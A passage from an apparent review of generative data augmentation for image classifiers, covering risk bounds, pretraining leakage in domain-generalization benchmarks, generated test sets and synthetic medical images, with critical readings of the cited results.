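Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, removed outside data altogether. They trained every generator and every classifier from scratch, and each generator learned only from the classifier's own training images. The study covers four generators:

- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short codes and makes new ones by decoding random codes
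- a standard diffusion model
- a score-based model, which is closely related to the standard diffusion model but uses a different noise schedule and sampler
- a flow-matching model, which learns to move noise towards images along straight paths.

The classifiers were a ResNet-18, two vision transformers (ViT and Swin-T) and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network. The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of images of handwritten digits, clothing, skin lesions and blood cells. Kua and Song added 0.2 to 8 generated images for each real one.

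The data processing inequality implies that these images cannot contain information about the world that the training set lacks, apart from what the designer built into the generator. Yet they sometimes helped a great deal. On CIFAR-100, training with eight images from the score-based model per real image raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 41.9% to 66.4%.

Longer training may account for some of this. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes over the data, so a training set nine times as large also meant nine times as many optimizer steps. As a control, they instead added the same number of ordinary augmented images, each a real image transformed by RandAugment, then cropped and flipped, so that the classifier took equally many steps either way. Ordinary augmentation reached most of the largest gains.

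The largest gains came from adding eight generated images per real one. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100 with one generated image per real one, in percent and averaged over three runs.

| Classifier | Nothing added | VAE | Score-based model | Ordinary augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.85 | 76.85 |
| ViT | 58.69 | 58.97 | 63.07 | 61.29 |
| Swin-T | 58.66 | 58.63 | 64.47 | 61.41 |
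| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 42.48 | 51.43 | 46.55 |
| ResNet-18, with a fifth of the real images | 51.07 | 49.00 | 55.39 | 55.56 |

Generated images helped the ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier, only when real images were scarce, and ordinary augmentation then helped just as much. The other three classifiers gained only about half to three fifths as much from ordinary augmentation as from the score-based model. For these three, the best generator also beat ordinary augmentation when Kua and Song added eight images per real one. So a generator can add something that RandAugment does not, even without outside data, at least for networks that learn poorly from small datasets.

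The control could have been stronger, because Kua and Song transformed each added image only once, before training began. Applying RandAugment afresh on every pass, as is common, would have shown the classifier more variety in the same number of steps. But their generators were also not the best available. Their standard diffusion model had an FID of 11.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 3.2 for a separately tuned one.

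About 67% of the real skin-lesion images belong to one class, but the added images were spread evenly over all seven. With eight added images per real one, both diffusion-type models and flow matching lowered the accuracy of three of the four classifiers. Ordinary augmentation with the same even spread raised accuracy for all four, so the change in class frequencies doesn't explain the losses. The fourth classifier, a ResNet-18, gained 4.5 points from the score-based model and 2.1 from ordinary augmentation.

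### The excess-risk bound

To explain why generated images sometimes help and sometimes hurt, Kua and Song extended an earlier theorem about generative augmentation. Let P be the distribution of real images, G that of generated ones, n the number of real training images and α the number of generated images per real one. The excess risk is R(f̂) − R(f*), where f̂ is the classifier trained on the mixture, f* is the best classifier of its type, and R is the risk on P. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors, the excess risk is at most the sum of these components:

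- The distance term is 2α/(1 + α) · M · d(P, G). Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to any event. This term is the possible cost of training on images from the wrong distribution.
- The sample-size term is M · √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)). It shrinks as the training set grows, and is the possible benefit of adding images.
- The stability terms are β · √(αn)/(1 + α) · √log(1/δ) and β · (log n + α log(αn))/(1 + α) · log(1/δ). Here β limits how much replacing one training image can change the classifier's loss on any image.
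- The dependence term is M · T · log n · log(1/δ) / (1 + α), where T measures how much replacing one real image can change the distribution of the generated set. It is zero for a generator that did not learn from the classifier's data.
- The last component is the classifier's average loss on its own training mixture.

Nobody can directly compute d(P, G), the distance between the distributions of real and generated images, but classifiers give a lower bound. If a classifier misclassifies 30% of real test images and 38% of generated ones, the distance must be at least 0.08. For each generator, Kua and Song took the largest such gap across 36 classifiers. On CIFAR-100, this gap was 0.08 for the score-based model and 0.70 for the VAE.

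If the loss is the error rate, M is 1. With one generated image per real one, the factor 2α/(1 + α) is 1, and the distance term is at least 0.08 for the score-based model and 0.70 for the VAE. With eight per real one, the factor is 16/9, and the distance term is at least 0.14 for the score-based model and 1.24 for the VAE. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the VAE at that ratio.

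The possible benefit is much smaller. CIFAR-100 has 45,000 training images in this study, so with δ = 0.05 the sample-size term is about 0.008 without generated images and 0.003 with eight per real image. The generated images therefore reduce this term by about 0.005 but increase the other by at least 0.14. Based on these two terms alone, the score-based model should have done harm, but ConvNeXt-V2 gained 24.5 points from it. Changes in stability or training loss could explain the difference, but Kua and Song did not estimate the stability and dependence terms.

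They therefore use the bound to interpret trends, not to predict the size or direction of a change. One trend is that generators with a larger estimated distance tended to help less on five of the six datasets. This may be partly because the distance estimates and the accuracy gains depend on some of the same test errors. Another trend is that the most accurate classifier gained least on the two CIFAR datasets, partly because accuracy can't rise by more than the original error rate. ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 was 23.3%, so it couldn't have gained as much as ConvNeXt-V2 did.

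Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026) did a similar study on tabular data in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, using two GANs to add examples of rare classes. They proved a bound based on Wasserstein distance, and one GAN consistently matched the real data better by that measure. But its examples did not reliably train better classifiers, and older oversampling methods often remained competitive.

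### Injuries and welds

For some tasks, a web search would find few relevant photographs, and a pretrained generator has had few to learn from. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, studied one such task, recognizing injuries in photographs from rescue robots. They had 362 images of 211 people and manikins with simulated wounds. They tried seven ways of generating images, most of them with pretrained generators, and enlarged each class to 2,000 training images for each of five injury tasks. The baseline was AugMix.

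No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks, but that is a demanding standard for such a small dataset. The following results are for a ResNet-50, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Average change in recall compared with AugMix | Tasks on which it beat AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter (generation from a reference photograph) | +6.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Editing with a learned word for the class | +4.2 | 4 of 5 |
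| Editing | +3.8 | 3 of 5 |
| StyleGAN, trained only on these images | −2.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Text prompts with a learned word for the class | −2.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Text prompts with a fine-tuned generator | −4.7 | 1 of 5 |
| OpenAI's image generator, without fine-tuning | −13.7 | 1 of 5 |

The three methods that start from a real photograph did better than AugMix on average. But the changes on individual tasks ranged from −26.9 to +32.6 points, and the validation sets contained only about a hundred images, from a single split. The experiment therefore can't show whether editing gives a useful gain.

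Zhang and colleagues also tested whether generated images were easy to classify. They picked about 50 images from each of five methods, choosing ones that looked coherent and clearly fitted their labels, and gave them to classifiers trained on real images with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones. Many generated wounds were clean, well lit and fully visible, unlike those in the real photographs. The selection probably made the images easier to classify than the generators' usual output, but the result is still consistent with the argument for steering generators towards hard images.

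The ranking was similar on a larger dataset of industrial welds. AugMix reached a recall of 80.5%, while the five generative methods reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. Training on real images alone gave 77.5%, but Zhang and colleagues say that baseline used 2,000 real images per class, while the augmented sets started from only 500. If so, generative editing made up for having fewer real images, but AugMix did better with very little computation.

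### From ordinary test sets to shifted ones

Geng and colleagues, Kua and Song, and Zhang and colleagues all tested on data much like the task's training data, so none of the three studies measured robustness to a new domain. Zhang and colleagues made sure no person appeared in both training and validation, which prevents one kind of leakage, but the scenes came from the same collection efforts.

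Kua and Song's derivation shows what changes when the domain does. Suppose that the classifier will meet a target distribution Q instead of P. Repeating the first step of their proof with Q gives a limit on the excess risk, on the target, of the best classifier for the training mixture:

2M · [d(Q, P) + α · d(Q, G)] / (1 + α)

If Q equals P, this is the distance term from before. Otherwise, adding generated images lowers the limit whenever G is closer to the target than P is. Suppose M = 1 and the target is at a distance of 0.4 from the real images and 0.2 from the generated ones. Adding one generated image per real image then lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.6. A generator that imitates the training set poorly and does badly on an ordinary test can therefore still help under shift. Stable Diffusion's sketches are a likely example, since they look little like ImageNet photographs.

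A generator that perfectly copies the training distribution is as far from the target as the training data is, d(Q, G) = d(Q, P), so adding more of its images doesn't change the limit. Augmentation for a new target therefore needs outside information about that target. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* A generator without outside data can still help if someone specifies which attributes to recombine, as Wiles and colleagues did when they used attribute labels to break a spurious correlation.

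Some findings from ordinary tests should carry over to tests under distribution shift. Generated aircraft with the wrong engines can mislead a classifier in either setting, and the effect of extra training steps can be mistaken for a benefit of the new images. The finding that generated images are easy to classify carries over less well, because an easy sketch of a lighthouse may still be useful to a classifier that has only seen photographs. The ranking of retrieved and generated images could also change, because under shift the formula applies to retrieved images too, with their distance from the target replacing d(Q, G). That distance may be small for a common style such as sketches, but the upstream data may contain nothing close to the images from a particular wildlife camera.

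## Whether the test domains had already been seen in pretraining

If a target domain is common on the web, images of it are easy to retrieve or generate, but the domain is hard to treat as unseen. A classifier can get information about it from its own pretrained weights or from a generator that learned from web images in the target style. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue that anyone who starts from a pretrained model brings the model's entire pretraining dataset into development.

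### Recalling sketches

Suppose a researcher holds out the sketches in PACS and trains on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, starting from a network whose pretraining data included thousands of captioned sketches. Before this training, the network classifies 95% of the held-out sketches correctly. Standard training overwrites some of what the network learned in pretraining, and accuracy falls to 80%. A new method that changes the weights less reaches 92%. The researcher could report a 12-point gain in generalization to sketches, but the method has only preserved an ability the network already had. If the test domain were thermal images and the pretraining data had included none, there would be little to preserve and the gain might disappear.

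The generator can cause the same problem even if the classifier's pretraining included no drawings. If Stable Diffusion generates extra giraffe images and some have flat colours and heavy outlines, the classifier trains on something close to the target domain, whether or not the prompt named a style. The natural control is a generator trained without sketches, and Bansal and Grover's ImageNet-only generator came close.

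The percentages in this example are invented, but Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found almost the same pattern on PACS as a whole. A CLIP model trained on 400 million web images scored 97.0% without training on PACS. Standard training on three of the four PACS domains lowered its average accuracy on the fourth to 85.2%. CLIPood, which keeps the weights and outputs close to the original CLIP's, reached 96.8%, which is 11.6 points above standard training but 0.2 points below the original CLIP.

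### ImageNet weights and the photograph domains

DomainBed and most earlier work started from networks pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels. To measure how much this affects the results, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-50 in two ways. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, while fine-tuning updates the whole network and so learns more from the training domains. They reason that if linear probing does as well as fine-tuning, most of the accuracy comes from pretraining. The table gives accuracy on PACS in percent and the distance (FID) between each domain and ImageNet.

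| Hidden domain | FID to ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | not given | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Fine-tuning the whole network added 31 points on sketches but nothing on photographs, so the ImageNet features were far from sufficient for sketches. On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. Fine-tuning did better only on clipart, the domain farthest from ImageNet.

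These results show how much accuracy depends on pretraining, but they are weaker evidence that the pretraining data contained the test domain. Theoretical work that Yu and colleagues cite has shown that fine-tuning on a few domains can damage good general features. Linear probing would then outperform fine-tuning even on a domain absent from the pretraining data.

They recommend weights from self-supervised training, which uses images without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%, which they take as a sign of less leakage. But the network was still pretrained on photographs, so they are not an unseen domain, even without labels. The comparison also depends on how easily a linear layer can use the features. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing reached only 7.5% on Office-Home while fine-tuning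 reached 53.8%. Differences in leakage alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Their revised protocol uses self-supervised weights, or random ones if the dataset is large enough to train from scratch. Where there are enough domains, it also tests each trained model on two hidden domains, which makes it harder to tune the settings to one target. Only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for both changes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) built NICO++ from 232,400 web photographs of 80 kinds of object.

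Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with self-supervised weights. The table gives each algorithm's average percent accuracy over five datasets, with its rank in brackets. SWAD is the weight averaging method from the FDS experiments. During training, RSC hides the features that the classifier relies on most. Fishr is designed to make the network behave similarly in all training domains.

| Algorithm | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 |
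|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |

The ranks exaggerate some of the changes. With the vision transformer, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh. SWAD's lead of 2.0 to 3.3 points over standard training is more convincing because it appears with all three sets of weights. RSC also did well, but Mucsányi and colleagues use the paper that introduced it as their example of leakage, because RSC's designers had compared variants on the PACS test domains.

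Yu and colleagues also compared these rankings with those from training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised weights, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised sets. They conclude that self-supervised weights are a better substitute for training from scratch. But with only ten algorithms, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the difference could be due to chance.

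### Sorting test images by what CLIP already knew

Teterwak and colleagues sorted individual test images instead of whole domains. For an image I and a text T such as "a photo of a dog", naming the correct class, they computed the cosine similarity of the two CLIP embeddings:

alignment(I, T) = ⟨f(I), g(T)⟩ / (‖f(I)‖ · ‖g(T)‖)

Here f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder, both before fine-tuning. The split excludes images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. It divides the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply. Every method was trained on the original, unsplit data from five DomainBed datasets. The table gives accuracy on held-out domains in percent. MIRO penalizes features that lose information contained in the pretrained ones.

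| Training | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Original test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

They conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and do not learn new features that generalize. CLIPood's accuracy falls by 27.6 points from the well-aligned to the poorly aligned images. But the accuracy of the network trained on the target domain also falls by 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop could be because the poorly aligned images are inherently harder. Many of them show the object at a small size or among other things.

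CLIPood also improved on the original CLIP by 9.0 points on poorly aligned images and 5.7 on well-aligned ones, so it did learn something useful from the training domains. But it closed only about a third of the gap between CLIP and the target-trained network on poorly aligned images, compared with almost half on well-aligned ones.

The alignment score measures how well CLIP already recognized an image, so a low score does not mean that CLIP had never seen the domain. Teterwak and colleagues also looked up each test image's nearest neighbour in the 400 million pretraining images, and how similar the neighbour was predicted accuracy only weakly. Finding out how much of CLIP's ability to recognize the images comes from having seen the domain would require removing the domain from the pretraining data and training CLIP again.

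### Training CLIP without drawings

An earlier study removed close matches to the test images from CLIP's pretraining data and found that CLIP still did well on sketches and renditions. But this left most of the domain in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were renditions.

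To remove the domain itself, they did the following:

1. They started from LAION-200M, a version of the web collection LAION-400M without near-duplicates.
2. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture, so a photograph with fine detail counted as natural and a drawing with flat surfaces as a rendition.
3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there.
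4. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They left out the rest as too uncertain.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on the natural images, on mixtures of the two sets and on random samples of LAION-200M.

They also cleaned the test sets, which contained images from other domains. Of 1,000 DomainNet "paintings" they inspected, 101 were natural images. The next table gives accuracy in percent on the cleaned sets, averaged over five natural and seven rendition test sets. Each training set has 57 million images.

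| CLIP's training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data reduced accuracy on renditions by more than half, without lowering it on natural images. The relative loss was similar with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. Much of CLIP's early success in narrowing the accuracy gap between ImageNet and its shifted test sets of sketches and renditions therefore came from having trained on such images.

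Yet the model trained only on natural images still generalized somewhat, classifying 17.8% of the renditions correctly in test sets with 200 to 1,000 classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. This is encouraging for augmentation with a modest number of drawings, although the drawings in these experiments were real, not generated.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control how often each kind of object appeared in the two sets, so part of the loss could come from rarer objects rather than from the missing style. But the missing style is the more likely cause, because swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed it on photographs.

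Their count of images also helps estimate how many renditions generators were trained on. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. If renditions are as common in LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's training set, it contains about 160 million of them. Training a generator only on the 57 million natural images, and then using it to augment photographs, would show how much of the gain on sketches remains when the generator's training data has no renditions. None of the augmentation experiments described so far did this.

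### Why leakage may not matter to a user

Someone who needs a program that recognizes sketches has no reason to avoid a network that has seen sketches. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a face recognition system trained on everyone in the world would never have to generalize to a new person, and its users would be perfectly happy. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend the strongest available pretrained weights when the aim is performance, and their stricter protocol only for comparing how well methods generalize from the training domains.

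| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Any pretraining, tested on real data from the place of use | Will this system work there? |
| Comparison with the pretrained model before fine-tuning | Did the method add anything to pretraining? |
| Target domain removed from the data of both classifier and generator | Does the method help in a domain that none of its data covered? |

For a user, the first test is enough, but its result holds only for the place where the data came from. On PACS, CLIPood scores 96.8%, compared with 97.2% for a network trained on the target domain. On the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, it scores 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for the target-trained network. A good result on a style that is common on the web is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a particular camera in a forest or a new scanner in a hospital. Claims that an augmentation prepares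 a model for unknown shifts need the third test, which takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining the large models.

### Generated images as a test set

Another remedy is to test on more domains, but labelled images of rare conditions are hard to collect. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether generated images could replace them. Its method, GenVal, presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, tests segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or car to every pixel.

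1. They trained an addition to Stable Diffusion v1.5 on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, so that it draws a scene to fit a given map of labelled regions.
2. They took the maps of Cityscapes validation images and generated new pictures from them, with captions ending in words such as "in snow" or "in night". The maps served as the correct answers.
3. They tested 40 existing segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on these pictures. For each class, the score divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers. It is then averaged over classes.
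4. They tested the same models on real photographs of bad weather, night and Indian streets, and computed the correlation between the real and generated scores.

The images were made without using photographs of the new conditions. The table compares the generated images with the simplest alternative, predicting the ranking from scores on ordinary Cityscapes images. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

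| Real condition | Correlation with Cityscapes scores | With generated images (v1.5) | With generated images (SDXL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For rain, snow and night, generated images predicted the real ranking much better than ordinary test images did. About 500 images were enough for a stable result. For fog and India, images from the smaller generator predicted the ranking no better than Cityscapes images did, so the value of the test depended on the generator.

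A high correlation means that the test ranks models in roughly the right order, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. In one example from Loiseau and colleagues, a DeepLab model beat a SETR model by 80.8 to 76.9 on Cityscapes, but SETR won by 61.7 to 45.0 on real snow. The generated snow also put SETR ahead, by 46.5 to 40.7, but SETR's score was 15 points lower than on real snow.

The order of the 40 models may also be easier to predict than one would expect with so many. On real night images, the best model of each of four older convolutional designs scored between 12 and 17, while the best of each of three transformer designs scored between 31 and 40. A test that only separated these two groups would show a strong correlation. Choosing between two similar transformers is harder. The correlations for single classes were often much lower, for example 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16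 for bicycles in India.

Simpler test images may sometimes be good enough. In the same study, a physics-based fog simulator reached a correlation of 0.82, while fog from a standard set of artificial corruptions reached only 0.70. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a high correlation between segmentation models' mean performance on artificial corruptions and on real bad weather. These results are compatible because an average over many corruptions can predict better than fog alone.

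In their October 2026 review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues describe this sort of testing as using synthetic data as a probe. Its main advantage is control. A researcher can vary only the lighting in a street scene, so a drop in accuracy has a known cause, whereas real photographs taken at night usually also differ in place and traffic. The review notes that researchers have explored this use of synthetic data much less than its use in training, and that conclusions from such tests depend on how faithful the simulation is.

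Generated test images help with the shortage of labelled data, but they do little to prevent leakage from pretraining. Stable Diffusion generates snow well because the web has many pictures of snow, and a classifier pretrained on the web was probably trained on many of them too. The models in GenVal avoided most of this problem because the only street scenes in their training data came from Cityscapes.

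### Training and testing with the same generator

A test becomes circular when the generator that made the test images also made some of the training images. Suppose half of real snow scenes show snow on the ground and half show falling snow, but a generator draws only snow on the ground. A model starts with 50% accuracy on each kind. After training on generated scenes, it gets 80% on snow on the ground and still 50% on falling snow. Its accuracy on real snow scenes has risen to 65%, but it would score 80% on a test set from the same generator, because that set also lacks falling snow. The model could also learn to use the generator's artifacts, which would raise its score on generated images without improving its accuracy on real ones.

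Recent generators still produce such artifacts. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, to recreate eight ImageNet classes from descriptions of the real photographs. Many of the images looked photorealistic, but a neural network could very easily tell them from real ones. For models trained only on generated images, error on generated test images still at least roughly indicated error on real ones, but the paper stresses the need to validate on real data.

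GenVal's correlations do not show whether generated tests are fair to models trained on generated images, because none of its 40 models had been trained on any. One could check this by adding such models. If they scored higher on the generated test than other models with the same score on the real test, the generated test would be biased in their favour. Using a different generator for the test than for the training images should reduce any bias, but probably not remove it, since many generators are trained on similar web images.

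Circularity is easy to avoid when real images are available for the final test. In a second experiment, Loiseau and colleagues painted objects such as zebras and sofas into street scenes, used the scenes to train a model to detect things that don't belong on a road, and tested it on real photographs. With the detector set to find 95% of the foreign objects, the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged fell from 11.8% to 8.1%. Pasting in objects cut from real photographs reduced the share to 8.5%, so the generator's advantage over pasting was small.

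Hand-picking the most realistic images made almost no difference to this training. But when Loiseau and colleagues used the painted objects to test the 40 models, the hand-picked images predicted the real results better than the full set did. Realism therefore seems to matter more for testing than for training, which fits several studies in the review by Hofmeijer and colleagues that found variation more useful than realism in training images.

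## Synthetic medical images for new hospitals and under-represented patients

Medical training sets often come from a few hospitals, and some diseases and groups of patients are rare in them. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both problems with diffusion models, on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report gains of 3.2% to 63.5% at new sites. These figures are hard to compare because the three tasks differ in the measure, the baseline and whether the generator was trained on images from the test site.

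### Sampling every group equally often

The method has three steps:

1. They train a diffusion model on the labelled images and, for two of the tasks, on unlabelled images as well. The condition is the diagnosis, sometimes together with an attribute such as the hospital or the patient's sex. For an unlabelled image, zeros take the place of the diagnosis.
2. They generate images with each value of the attribute equally often, but keep the diagnoses at their original frequencies.
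3. They train the diagnostic network on a mixture of real and generated images, and choose the proportions on validation data.

The mixture resembles the one Wiles and colleagues proposed and relies on the same assumption, that only the frequencies of attributes differ between the training and target data. This is plausible for the proportions of men and women at one clinic, but less so for a new hospital that uses a different stain or scanner.

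The table shows what each generator had to work with. All gains are relative, not in percentage points.

| Task | Unlabelled images for the generator | Generated share in training | Gain at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 1.8 million, from the training hospitals | 50% | Accuracy +48.5% over no augmentation, +3.2% over colour augmentation |
| Chest X-rays | None | 100% | Mean AUC +5.2% |
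| Skin photographs | From the training population and both target populations | 75% | Sensitivity for high-risk conditions, up to +63.5% |

### Tissue slides and the choice of baseline

The tissue slides come from Camelyon17, and neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on slides from the test hospital. The best variant combined generated patches with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The resulting classifier was 48.5% more accurate than one trained without augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real patches with the same colour changes.

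Dividing 1.485 by 1.032 gives 1.439, so the colour changes alone raised accuracy by about 44%. If the plain network got 60% of the patches right, for example, colour augmentation would bring it to 86.3% and generated patches to 89.1%. Whatever the true accuracies were, generated patches added at most 3.1 percentage points over colour augmentation, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

A network trained without augmentation is a weak baseline on this dataset. Gao and colleagues got a 39% relative gain over standard training from stain jitter alone, so the 3.2% figure is the better estimate of what the diffusion model added.

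The baseline also seems to have changed between versions of the paper. In a preprint with the same title, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) reported a gain of 7.7 percentage points over no augmentation. That would be a relative gain of 48.5% only if the baseline accuracy were 16%, but half the patches show tumour, so guessing would get 50%. The two versions must therefore describe different runs.

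Generated patches also helped when labels were scarce. Ktena and colleagues reduced the number of labelled patches from two of the three training hospitals, to as few as one. At the new hospital, combining generated patches with colour changes still beat colour changes alone by about 4.3%, and by about 5% with 1,000 to 10,000 labelled patches. The combination also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst training hospitals, by 20 percentage points according to the paper's text and by 30 according to its summary table.

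These results suggest a small but fairly consistent benefit. However, only the generator used the 1.8 million unlabelled patches. The comparison does not include a classifier that also learned from them directly, through the kind of contrastive pretraining that Qu and Xie used.

### Chest X-rays without target images

For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize five conditions, using 201,055 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They tested it on 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

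The generator did not train on any NIH images, but it had a small advantage over the classifier because it also learned from CheXpert images with uncertain labels. Training the classifier on generated images alone gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. It raised mean AUC on the NIH images by 5.2% and reduced the AUC gap between men and women by 44.6%. The absolute reduction was 0.031, which implies that the gap fell from about 0.070 to 0.039.

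AUC rose by 21.1% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but barely changed for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). If the baseline AUCs were similar across conditions, cardiomegaly alone accounts for about four fifths of the 5.2% average gain. That average is relative to a baseline without augmentation, and the paper shows the comparison with RandAugment only in a chart.

Generating equal numbers of men and women cannot explain the smaller gap between the sexes, because in this task the generator's only condition was the diagnosis. Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as a form of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training set. That is consistent with this result, but with one training collection and one test collection, it is hard to tell the effect of regularization from a chance match between the two.

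### Skin photographs and unlabelled images from the target

The largest gain was on the skin photographs. The labelled training images came from a remote dermatology service in Hawaii and California. The hardest test set came from Australia and consisted mostly of high-risk cases. The classifier distinguished 27 conditions, and the main measure was the share of high-risk cases it recognized (its sensitivity for high-risk conditions).

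To test under-representation, Ktena and colleagues removed images of men from the training set. Their "more skewed" set, where the gain was 63.5%, kept 8,972 images of women and 115 of men. (They also built a more extreme set with 19 men.) Adding three generated images for every real one, with men in half of the generated images, raises the share of men in training from 1.3% to 38%. But the generator has to learn what skin cancer looks like on men from very few labelled examples.

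In this setting, sensitivity rose by 27.3% on American images and 63.5% on Australian ones, compared with a pretrained network without augmentation. A 63.5% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 65%, for example. The gap between the sexes in Australia shrank by a factor of 7.5. The summary table gives a reduction of 0.044, so if both figures describe the same setting, the gap fell from about five percentage points to less than one.

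The preprint lists four conditions as high-risk, including urticaria (hives), while the published paper lists three. Both versions report the same gains of 27.3% and 63.5%, so one of the definitions may be wrong.

The generator was also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and from Colombia, the source of an easier test set, so the experiment is a case of domain adaptation. The generator uses the same weights to reproduce Australian photographs and to draw a requested disease, so a melanoma it generates may resemble Australian photographs in lighting, framing or skin.

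The generator may even have trained on the test photographs themselves, though without their diagnoses. The paper gives 6,639 images as the size of both the Australian dataset and the Australian test set, so this is what happened unless there were more unlabelled images from the same source.

A clinic with an archive of undiagnosed photographs could use the method this way, but the result does not show how well the method would work at a clinic whose photographs the generator has never seen. The comparison also favours generation, because none of the baselines, such as RandAugment or oversampling the rarer sex, used the unlabelled photographs. Training a generator without the Australian images would show how much of the 63.5% came from them.

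Three dermatologists each checked 488 generated images and found only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. When they could make a diagnosis, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time. Other dermatologists, looking at real photographs of the same conditions, agreed with their colleagues' diagnosis 54% of the time. The usable generated images therefore seem to show their conditions about as clearly as real photographs do, although different dermatologists rated the two sets.

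Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are especially typical examples. The training set had few melanomas, and experts were highly confident about only five of them. Another proposed explanation is that generated images make the classifier's features more alike across sites. By one measure, the features were 18.6% closer than with hand-designed augmentation. But RandAugment brought them closer still without improving sensitivity in Australia, so closer features alone cannot explain the gain.

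### Why the argument for augmentation can become circular

Kulynych and colleagues use the study by Ktena and colleagues as a test case for a general objection. Let P be the distribution of the developer's own data and Q that of the target. Augmentation succeeds if the classifier trained with it has a lower average loss on Q than the classifier trained without it. The objection runs as follows:

1. Generated data can reflect only what their source contains. The source may be the developer's own dataset, another institution's data, a pretrained model or expert knowledge.
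2. If the source is the developer's own dataset, the generated data reproduce P, including its biases. They may regularize the classifier, but they add no information about Q.
3. To correct systematically for a difference between P and Q, the source must therefore contain outside information about Q.
4. Even then, the added data may do harm. Finding out requires an estimate of the loss on Q, and that takes labelled examples from Q. Validation on P is no substitute when the two distributions differ systematically.
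5. A lack of data from Q is often the reason for augmenting in the first place. Developers in that position cannot check whether the augmentation worked.

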